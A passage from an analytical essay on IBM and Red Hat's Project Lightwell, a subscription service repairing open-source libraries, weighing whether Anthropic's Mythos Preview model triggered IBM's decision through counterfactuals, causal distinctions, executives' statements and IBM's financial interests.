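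A short embargo is still useful because it lets some companies repair their servers before the patch reveals the flaw to everyone, but a long one protects members less and keeps everyone else waiting. IBM mentions an "embargo window" in its announcements but doesn't give its length.

### When upstream fixes the flaw differently

Although Duffy works on Lightwell, she gave one of the clearest accounts of how a private fix can go wrong. If a company installs one vendor's patch and the upstream project then fixes the problem differently, the company is left with a fork, a separate version of the code that somebody has to maintain.

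In the photo library, Red Hat might reject any title longer than 256 characters. The volunteers might instead set aside more memory and accept titles of up to 1,000 characters. Either change would remove the vulnerability. But if another part of the bank's app comes to rely on the 256-character limit, it could fail when the bank later upgrades to version 3.2. If such differences accumulate over several years, the bank could find it harder to leave Lightwell than it was to join.

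Red Hat's policy is to offer every applicable fix to the upstream project and keep as few private changes as possible. If the project doesn't accept a fix, Red Hat maintains it for subscribers until upstream has a suitable one. This spares the bank the work, and it removes much of the danger when active maintainers want the patch. Some danger remains when nobody maintains the library, because an upstream fix may never arrive and Red Hat would have to maintain the separate version for as long as customers use it.

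Rudra's headline refers to a related complaint, that Lightwell doesn't wait for maintainers to act. Waiting may be pointless for an old version like 2.4, which the volunteers may never plan to update again. Not waiting is harder to justify when the flaw is in their current version. The maintainers know the code better than Red Hat does and might notice that the proposed fix breaks something. If they learn about the flaw late, they also have less time to prepare their own release before the embargo ends.

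Contributing fixes upstream doesn't free maintainers from work either. Duffy acknowledged that reviewing AI-generated patches takes a lot of labour, particularly when they are enormous or ignore a project's rules. A small, tested patch from an experienced engineer is much easier to review, and the engineer can answer questions about it. Josh Bressers, who hosts the podcast and used to work at Red Hat, told her that the worst outcome would be for maintainers to burn out and quit, which he expects to happen if nothing changes. He was enthusiastic about Lightwell because of Red Hat's record of working with upstream projects. The volunteers may be more enthusiastic if some of the 20,000 engineers help them look after the code than if they only receive more patches.

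### Companies with too many patches already

For customers who already have a backlog of patches, Lightwell could make it longer. Suppose a bank can test 50 updates a month but already receives 60. It falls behind by ten a month, and another 20 fixes a month from Lightwell would raise that to 30. Joining would give the bank access to more fixes but wouldn't make its servers any safer unless it installed the most important ones first.

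IBM and Red Hat's main reply is that backports need less testing than upgrades. If the bank could test them twice as fast, it might deal with all 80 updates in a month. That is plausible for a one-line change to version 2.4, and Red Hat also tests that each package's original behaviour hasn't changed. But a backport saves time only when it replaces an upgrade that the bank would otherwise have had to make. Even a small fix is extra work if it is for a flaw that the bank had never heard of.

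The two companies have also recruited consultancies, including Accenture and Deloitte, to help customers work out which libraries they use and connect their systems to Lightwell. IBM sells similar help itself. A Network subscription doesn't include help applying patches, so a company without the staff to install them may have to pay for consultants as well as the fixes.

In June, IBM and Red Hat brought in the security company Palo Alto Networks to provide virtual patching, which blocks an attack before it reaches the faulty software. The bank, for example, could add a network rule that rejects any uploaded photograph with a title longer than 256 characters. It could do this in minutes without changing the app, which would give it time to test the repaired library. The bank would still have to install the repaired library, because a photograph might reach the faulty one by a route the rule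 doesn't cover, such as an email attachment.

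## Was Mythos the cause of IBM's decision?

Krishna told investors on IBM's 22 July earnings call that the company had considered a business like Lightwell before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview (Benzinga, *Transcript*, 2026). He said companies run a useful application for seven to ten years, while open-source projects are good at fixing only the latest version of their code and perhaps the one before. IBM had looked at that gap "historically" and wanted to fill it. But five years ago the work would have taken "an army of people", with experts in each piece of software, and it wasn't clear that IBM could make money from it.

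AI models can now do much of those experts' work, which in Krishna's account made the repairs affordable. He said the release of Mythos had sped up the discovery of flaws at IBM's clients, and that this creates a market worth billions of dollars. His remark in May that Mythos was "the critical triggering factor" therefore explains only the demand for fixes, not the lower cost of supplying them.

### What a trigger explains

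Suppose the bank has known for years that two volunteers look after its photo library. On Monday, criminals rob a rival bank through a similar library. On Tuesday, the first bank's directors approve $500,000 for repairs because they don't want to be next, and they tell customers that the bank has always put security first.

The robbery is the triggering cause, the event that set off the decision at that particular time, given conditions already in place. The bank's dependence on two volunteers is a standing condition. Without it, there would have been nothing to repair, but it already existed a week earlier, so it can't explain why the directors acted on Tuesday. Their reason is what they hoped to achieve, which was to avoid a robbery. What they told customers is a public justification, which may not match their reason. If the bank's insurer, frightened by the robbery, had threatened to raise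 its premium, the directors' reason would be to save money, but the robbery would still be the trigger.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske drew a related distinction between triggering causes and structuring causes. A structuring cause determines which effect a trigger has. When a room cools and the furnace comes on, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the work of the electrician who connected the thermostat to the furnace. If the electrician had connected it to the garage door instead, the same fall in temperature would have opened the door.

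If Krishna is right, Mythos explains why IBM made an announcement in late May, but not why it announced a subscription service for repairing open-source libraries. The reasons for that choice are IBM's purchase of Red Hat, Red Hat's long experience of backporting, and the arrival of models that can write code. CNBC's word "pivotal" could refer to both the timing and the choice of product, but Krishna's own phrase refers only to the timing.

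### Krishna's reasoning

Krishna has never set out his whole argument in one place, but his interviews and the July call suggest that it goes roughly like this:

1. More people can now attack software, and they can do it faster.
2. Companies depend on open-source code that too few people maintain, often in versions that the original project no longer fixes.
3. The kind of AI that finds and exploits flaws can also write and test fixes.
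4. IBM and Red Hat have the engineers and the knowledge to check those fixes and stand behind them.
5. Enough companies will pay for this to make it worth IBM's while.

IBM should therefore sell repairs, and should start now.

The second and fourth premises were true long before April. The third is about AI models in general. Krishna told Masters of Scale that when Mythos came along, "it wasn't just Mythos", because the large models that companies build products on could by then understand and write code. IBM quickly decided that it could use them to fix "at least all open source". Krishna preferred this to worrying about a list of 10,000 flaws.

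The fourth premise is weaker without the third. IBM claims deep expertise in only about a sixth of the open-source packages it uses. Krishna told investors that IBM had used AI models to build "kind of a factory" that could patch software none of its people knew well. The engineers' knowledge alone would support a repair service for perhaps 10,000 packages, but not one that accepts any package a customer brings in.

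Only the first premise depends on Mythos specifically, and only partly. According to Krishna, experts could already find the same flaws with other models, and Mythos let people of average skill find them too. Attackers had been getting faster for years before Mythos.

The fifth premise partly depends on the first. A bank that has left flaws unpatched for years has no obvious reason to start paying for more patches until it believes that many more people can use those flaws against it. That belief is enough to make the bank a customer, even if it's wrong. The evidence that Mythos lets people of average skill carry out attacks is still mixed, but Mythos could have triggered Lightwell by frightening IBM's clients, even if they and Krishna overestimated how much easier attacks had become.

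### If Mythos had never existed

Without Mythos Preview, OpenAI might still have produced GPT-5.5, which researchers were testing by May. GPT-5.5 was far worse than Mythos Preview at attacking browsers, but it exploited about three-quarters as many flaws on the broader ExploitGym test. IBM also had a way to get access to OpenAI's models. According to Axios, Lightwell drew on OpenAI's programme for defenders as well as on Project Glasswing. On 22 June, 25 days after the Lightwell announcement, IBM (2026) joined OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program and launched a service that uses OpenAI's models to find flaws in clients' software and confirm that they are real.

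So by early summer IBM would have had capable models to work with, and its clients would have faced much of the same danger, though they might have paid less attention to it. Anthropic had declared its model too risky for general release and recruited some of the world's best-known companies to use it first. A bank's board is much more likely to discuss that than a benchmark score.

The delay would probably have been short. Six days after Anthropic's announcement, Fortune (2026) quoted Lindner, a sceptic who thought attackers could get into companies with existing tools. Even Lindner expected China to have a version of Mythos in five or six months, and an open-source version to appear within a year or two. IBM already wanted this market and had the engineers, so it would probably have launched something similar within a year or so, though perhaps on a smaller scale and with less publicity.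 If that guess is right, Mythos affected when Lightwell appeared more than whether it appeared at all.

### If volunteers had not been overloaded

Now suppose Mythos Preview had still arrived, but every widely used open-source project had a paid team able to fix a severe flaw within a day. The bank could report the missing length check directly to the photo library's maintainers and have a patch for version 3.2 the next morning. It would have much less need for a clearinghouse.

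But the bank still runs version 2.4, which the maintainers may have stopped updating years ago. A well-run project can reasonably tell its users to upgrade, so Red Hat could still have sold the bank a backport, as it has done for decades with software in its own products. Mythos might then have led to a larger Red Hat subscription, without a $5 billion commitment or 20,000 engineers.

The shortage of maintainers helps explain why IBM thought so much repair work was going undone, but not why IBM acted when it did, because the shortage is much older than Mythos.

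### If AI could not write patches

Finally, suppose AI could find and exploit flaws but couldn't help fix them. Krishna told Masters of Scale that even with so many people, "it would have been impossible" without current AI tools to promise customers a well-constructed fix for whatever open-source software they submitted.

A example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an engineer who has never seen a particular library needs ten working days to understand it, repair a flaw and test the result, and an AI model cuts this to two days. A team of 100 engineers, each working 220 days a year, could then repair 2,200 flaws a year without AI and 11,000 with it. Without AI, the team would need about four and a half years to repair the 10,000 flaws on Krishna's list, and other people's models would find many more in that time. With AI, it would need about eleven months.

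IBM could still have sold scanning, advice and network rules that block known attacks, and it could have supported the packages its engineers knew well. But it couldn't have offered Lightwell in its present form.

Lightwell therefore depends more on AI's ability to write code than on Mythos. Another model could have alarmed IBM's customers, but without AI the repairs would have taken too long. That doesn't make AI's coding ability the trigger, however. On 22 April, in its prepared remarks on first-quarter results, IBM (2026) reported that all its software developers were using Bob, its AI coding system, and were on average 45% more productive. Bob was already being used for security work. IBM seems to have had much of what it needed to repair other people's libraries some time before it set out to do so, as one would expect if something else triggered the decision.

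Models may have become good enough at writing patches only in early 2026, at about the same time as Mythos appeared. In that case IBM might have launched Lightwell in the spring simply because it had become possible. Krishna compared the present with "five years ago", which doesn't show when the economics changed. Knowing whether IBM turned the idea down again in 2025 would help, but he hasn't said.

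### IBM first drew a different lesson

IBM responded publicly to Mythos on 9 April, two days after Anthropic's announcement. *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026) argued that AI models themselves should be open, which is a separate issue from Project Lightwell. Rob Thomas runs IBM's software business and is the company's chief commercial officer.

Thomas argued from a pattern in the history of software, in which a technology begins as a product, becomes a platform and ends up as infrastructure that many others depend on. A company can do well by keeping a product closed. But no company can foresee every way infrastructure might fail or every way someone might abuse it, so outside scrutiny makes it more secure than secrecy does. He saw AI becoming infrastructure and concluded that people outside a few companies should be able to inspect, challenge and improve the most important models.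 He understood why Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, but he was wary of leaving knowledge of such systems in so few hands.

The essay gives little attention to the most obvious objection, that openly releasing a model that writes exploits also gives it to attackers. Maintainers can publish a repaired version of a flawed open-source library, but nobody can recall an open model from criminals who have already copied it.

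Thomas's account of open source is also hard to reconcile with the condition of many projects. He credited its security to open foundations combined with "serious governance, active maintenance, and broad scrutiny". Anyone may read the photo library's code, but only two people maintain it. Lightwell could supply some of the maintenance that Thomas assumes, so the service is compatible with his essay. However, he doesn't propose such a service there or mention the shortage of people to fix flaws.

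There is also some tension between them. Thomas wrote that in security "visibility is not the enemy of resilience". Seven weeks later IBM announced a service that keeps some flaws secret until its members have the fix. Red Hat's chief executive, Matt Hicks, explained the change in an interview, *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks* (Millward, 2026). He said open-source developers used to describe flaws freely because the flaws were often hard to exploit. Now that AI can build exploits, Hicks thought developers had to release patches first and share details within "smaller trusted circles". Red Hat had always done this for the worst flaws, and it was becoming the default.

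Openness also suits IBM commercially. Thomas argued that when the foundations are open, profits move to implementation, reliability and trust, all of which IBM sells. Krishna said in June that IBM is not a provider of foundation models and expects them to become commodities.

So the same event led one senior IBM executive to call for open models and, within weeks, led the company to sell patches. This is a good reason to be careful about calling Mythos the cause of IBM's decision. Mythos made IBM's leaders think about security and openness, but it didn't make it obvious what they should sell.

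### How quickly IBM moved

Krishna's prepared remarks on 22 April, 15 days after the announcement, didn't mention Mythos. He told investors that security risks were rising "in an AI-driven world" and recommended IBM Concert, an existing product that looks for vulnerabilities and automates repairs. Companies seldom discuss unfinished products on earnings calls, and these remarks mainly covered January to March. Still, the omission is some evidence that IBM had not yet decided to commit $5 billion because of Mythos.

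If the decision came after 22 April, IBM had at most 36 days to settle the plan, recruit its first customers and run pilots with them. That is fast for a company of its size, but the people involved describe a rush. Krishna (2026) wrote in *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors* that staff at IBM and Red Hat "quickly mobilized" after Mythos appeared. Hellekson told RedMonk that he had been working 18-hour days on Lightwell for several weeks.

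Hellekson also said that before Mythos, Red Hat had begun building systems for automated scanning and for moving the findings quickly towards a fix. These systems were for Red Hat's own products, which already had staff and agreed service levels. This earlier work explains how IBM could move so fast, and it suggests that Red Hat expected the problem. It doesn't show that IBM had already decided to repair software outside its products.

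IBM's own use of Mythos Preview is weaker evidence for Krishna's claim than one might expect. In June he spoke of what IBM had been running "for the last few months", which suggests that it had the model by April or soon after. But he also said that the model had found nothing that others couldn't, so the reason for launching Lightwell wasn't that Mythos had found an alarming new class of flaw in IBM's products. IBM's staff may have been struck by how easy the model was to use, which is what worried Krishna.

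IBM hasn't published the date its executives approved Lightwell, so the order of events fits Krishna's account well but can't prove it. News reports add little evidence. WatersTechnology's *IBM’s ‘multi-billion-dollar opportunity’ securing open-source software*, for instance, describes Lightwell as a response to Mythos but offers only IBM's own statements as evidence.

### Banks and Washington

The eleven early adopters IBM has named are all financial companies. Nine are banks, and the other two are the card networks Visa and Mastercard. Telecom Live reports that Mythos had worried banks and governments worldwide. At least one of the eleven, JPMorganChase, knew the model first-hand as a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

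Alarm over Mythos would help to explain why so many large competitors signed up for one supplier's untried service within weeks. But IBM also knew these companies well, and in its April remarks it named two of them, Visa and Royal Bank of Canada, as clients that were modernising their systems with its help. Its chief financial officer, Jim Kavanaugh, told investors in July that 45 of the top 50 banks run important systems on its mainframes, the large computers that process huge numbers of transactions. If IBM had wanted to test any new security service quickly, it would probably have called much the same companies. Its customer base therefore explains why the adopters were banks and card networks, but worry over Mythos better explains why they signed up so quickly.

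The role of regulators is less clear. A bank that expects its supervisor to ask about Mythos has good reason to join a repair scheme beforehand. But when Krishna listed the eleven companies in his July letter, he didn't say any regulator had pressed them to join.

Besides mentioning talks with very senior US officials, Krishna told Axios that "at least some people in the government" wanted the private sector to come up with an answer like Lightwell. A week before IBM's announcement, the White House had pulled an executive order on AI after officials disagreed about how to handle cybersecurity fears and how far to regulate the technology. At that point, a private scheme backed by $5 billion could appeal to officials who wanted action without new rules.

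The timing of these conversations fits Krishna's claim, but the conversations don't show that the government caused IBM's decision. Krishna didn't say that officials had asked for the idea, and he didn't name any of them.

### A weakness that was already there

Some of the people closest to Lightwell give Mythos a smaller role. According to RedMonk's summary of its interview, Hellekson and his interviewer, James Governor, agreed that Mythos mostly revealed how bad things already were. (Red Hat is a client of RedMonk, which describes the interview as independent.) In the interview, Hellekson said that the number of vulnerabilities had been "inexorably rising" even before Mythos. Hicks told Millward that companies would no longer put up with poor patching, "whether it was the (Anthropic) Mythos moment, whatever created it". He thought the problem had always been there and that AI was forcing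 people to deal with it quickly.

This contradicts the idea that Mythos created the need for Lightwell, but not Krishna's claim that Mythos was the trigger, because people often act on an old problem only when they find out about it. For example, a homeowner whose roof has been rotting for 20 years may call the builders only after a surveyor finds the rot.

Hicks's remark also suggests that "Mythos" may have become a convenient name for a year's progress in AI, since the head of Red Hat doesn't seem much concerned with whether the trigger was Mythos or something else. Krishna's remarks sometimes suggest this too. He moves easily from Mythos to large language models in general, and the things he fears most, such as faster attacks, don't depend on any one model.

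### What IBM stands to gain

Krishna has been open about wanting to make money. In June he said "It's not altruistic", though he thought it was good for society, and promised a fair price rather than a "usurious" one. In July he told investors that a subscription to the repaired packages costs $1 million a year.

He put the total market for protecting open-source software at perhaps $5 billion, $10 billion or $15 billion, but stressed that it was early. If he meant annual sales, the lowest figure would require 5,000 subscribers at the July price. He said IBM would judge itself by how many hundreds of clients it could sign up over "the first many months".

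If Lightwell signs up 300 clients, they would bring in $300 million a year, less than half a percent of IBM's revenue at its second-quarter rate. Its 20,000 engineers would cost $1 billion a year even at an implausibly low $50,000 each. So Lightwell would lose a lot of money at first, unless the engineers' work also benefits other IBM products. Krishna expects the business to grow because each new client will teach IBM more about which fixes the others need.

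IBM has a second financial interest, in Red Hat itself. *IBM CEO’s Letter To Investors Spoke To Deeply Held Leadership Principle* (Millward, 2026) puts Red Hat's sales at about $8 billion a year. That business would suffer if large companies came to see open-source software as too dangerous to use. Hellekson told RedMonk that without some lasting way to make open source safer, the whole model was at risk. IBM might therefore think Lightwell worthwhile even if subscriptions never cover its costs.

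This is consistent with Krishna's explanation. IBM could have acted for money and still have acted in May because of Mythos. Krishna said in June that IBM tends to miss new technologies when "the business model doesn't align", and gave the public cloud as an example. IBM had seen the opportunity in open-source repair years before but had no business model that worked. AI cut the cost of the repairs, and then Mythos gave clients a reason to pay for them.

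IBM's financial interest matters more when judging how far to trust Krishna. IBM sells protection against the danger he describes, so it gains if people take that danger seriously. By August he was using Lightwell to persuade other technology companies to resell IBM's products. "Who other than IBM could do something like Lightwell", he asked Millward in *IBM CEO Krishna* (2026). IBM's ties to Anthropic have also grown. EconoTimes' *Cisco and IBM Plan Distinct Cybersecurity Uses for Claude Mythos* (2026) reported in November that IBM plans to use Mythos in Concert Protect, a service that will scan customers' code. IBM expects to make the service generally available in early 2027.

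On the other hand, Krishna has also said things that wouldn't help him frighten customers into buying. Days after the launch, he told a live audience that Mythos had found nothing other models couldn't. In the August interview, he added that waves of cyberattacks were "not new and unique to AI" and compared this one with the threats that led companies to adopt firewalls. These remarks make his original claim more believable, because he evidently wasn't giving Mythos as much credit as he could.

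IBM's share price may have affected the size of the announcement. On 19 May, Farhath (2026) noted in *IBM Is The Newest Member Of Project Glasswing* that the shares had lost 25% of their value since the start of the year. Nine days later IBM announced a $5 billion commitment, and Governor observed that the price rose on the news. An executive under pressure from shareholders has good reason to attach a large sum to an idea and to connect it with a widely discussed AI model. This is a reason to be wary of the $5 billion figure, but it doesn't explain why IBM chose to repair open-source libraries.

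The free programme for universities and non-profit groups counts slightly in IBM's favour. If all of the roughly 285 institutions that IBM (2026) invited joined, their subscriptions would be worth about $285 million a year at the July price. Few of them would have paid that much, so the programme costs IBM far less than that. It may also win IBM some goodwill and future customers.

### The July letter

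On 14 July, Krishna warned investors that IBM had had a poor second quarter, with revenue up only 1% to $17.2 billion. In his letter, he said the main cause was that clients had rushed in the last weeks of June to buy servers, storage and memory before prices went up, and had put off large purchases from IBM. He added that clients "were distracted with rapidly-evolving, industry-wide cybersecurity concerns", and admitted that IBM's own teams had "faltered". IBM's shares fell by more than 25%.

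Krishna named Mythos as the distraction when he spoke to CNBC, although the letter doesn't. ITPro's *‘We did not adapt and move quickly enough’* (2026) reports him saying that Mythos was making clients stop and ask how much they needed to spend on security, and that they were "pausing on new deals until they know". Investors seem to have believed him, as shares in security companies rose after his comments, with CrowdStrike up 12%.

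So the worry that helped IBM sell Lightwell may also have reduced its other sales. In the same letter, Krishna called the period after Mythos "an unprecedented opportunity", a franker account of his motive than IBM's announcement in May. If clients were already delaying purchases in April and May to work out their security budgets, IBM's sales staff would have heard about it, and IBM would have had a strong reason to offer those clients something for security. But Krishna doesn't say in the letter when the distraction began.

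A chief executive explaining bad results has an obvious reason to blame events outside the company, and the distraction probably had little effect on the results. On the call eight days later, Krishna said that about a third of the delayed deals had already closed. He attributed the delays to rising hardware prices and didn't cite cybersecurity as a cause again. If fear of Mythos had been holding those clients back, it's hard to see why so many would have signed within three weeks, while the danger remained.

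Krishna can't have invented the story about Mythos to excuse the quarter's shortfall. He named Mythos as the trigger for Lightwell on 28 May, before the deals that caused most of the shortfall slipped in the last weeks of June.
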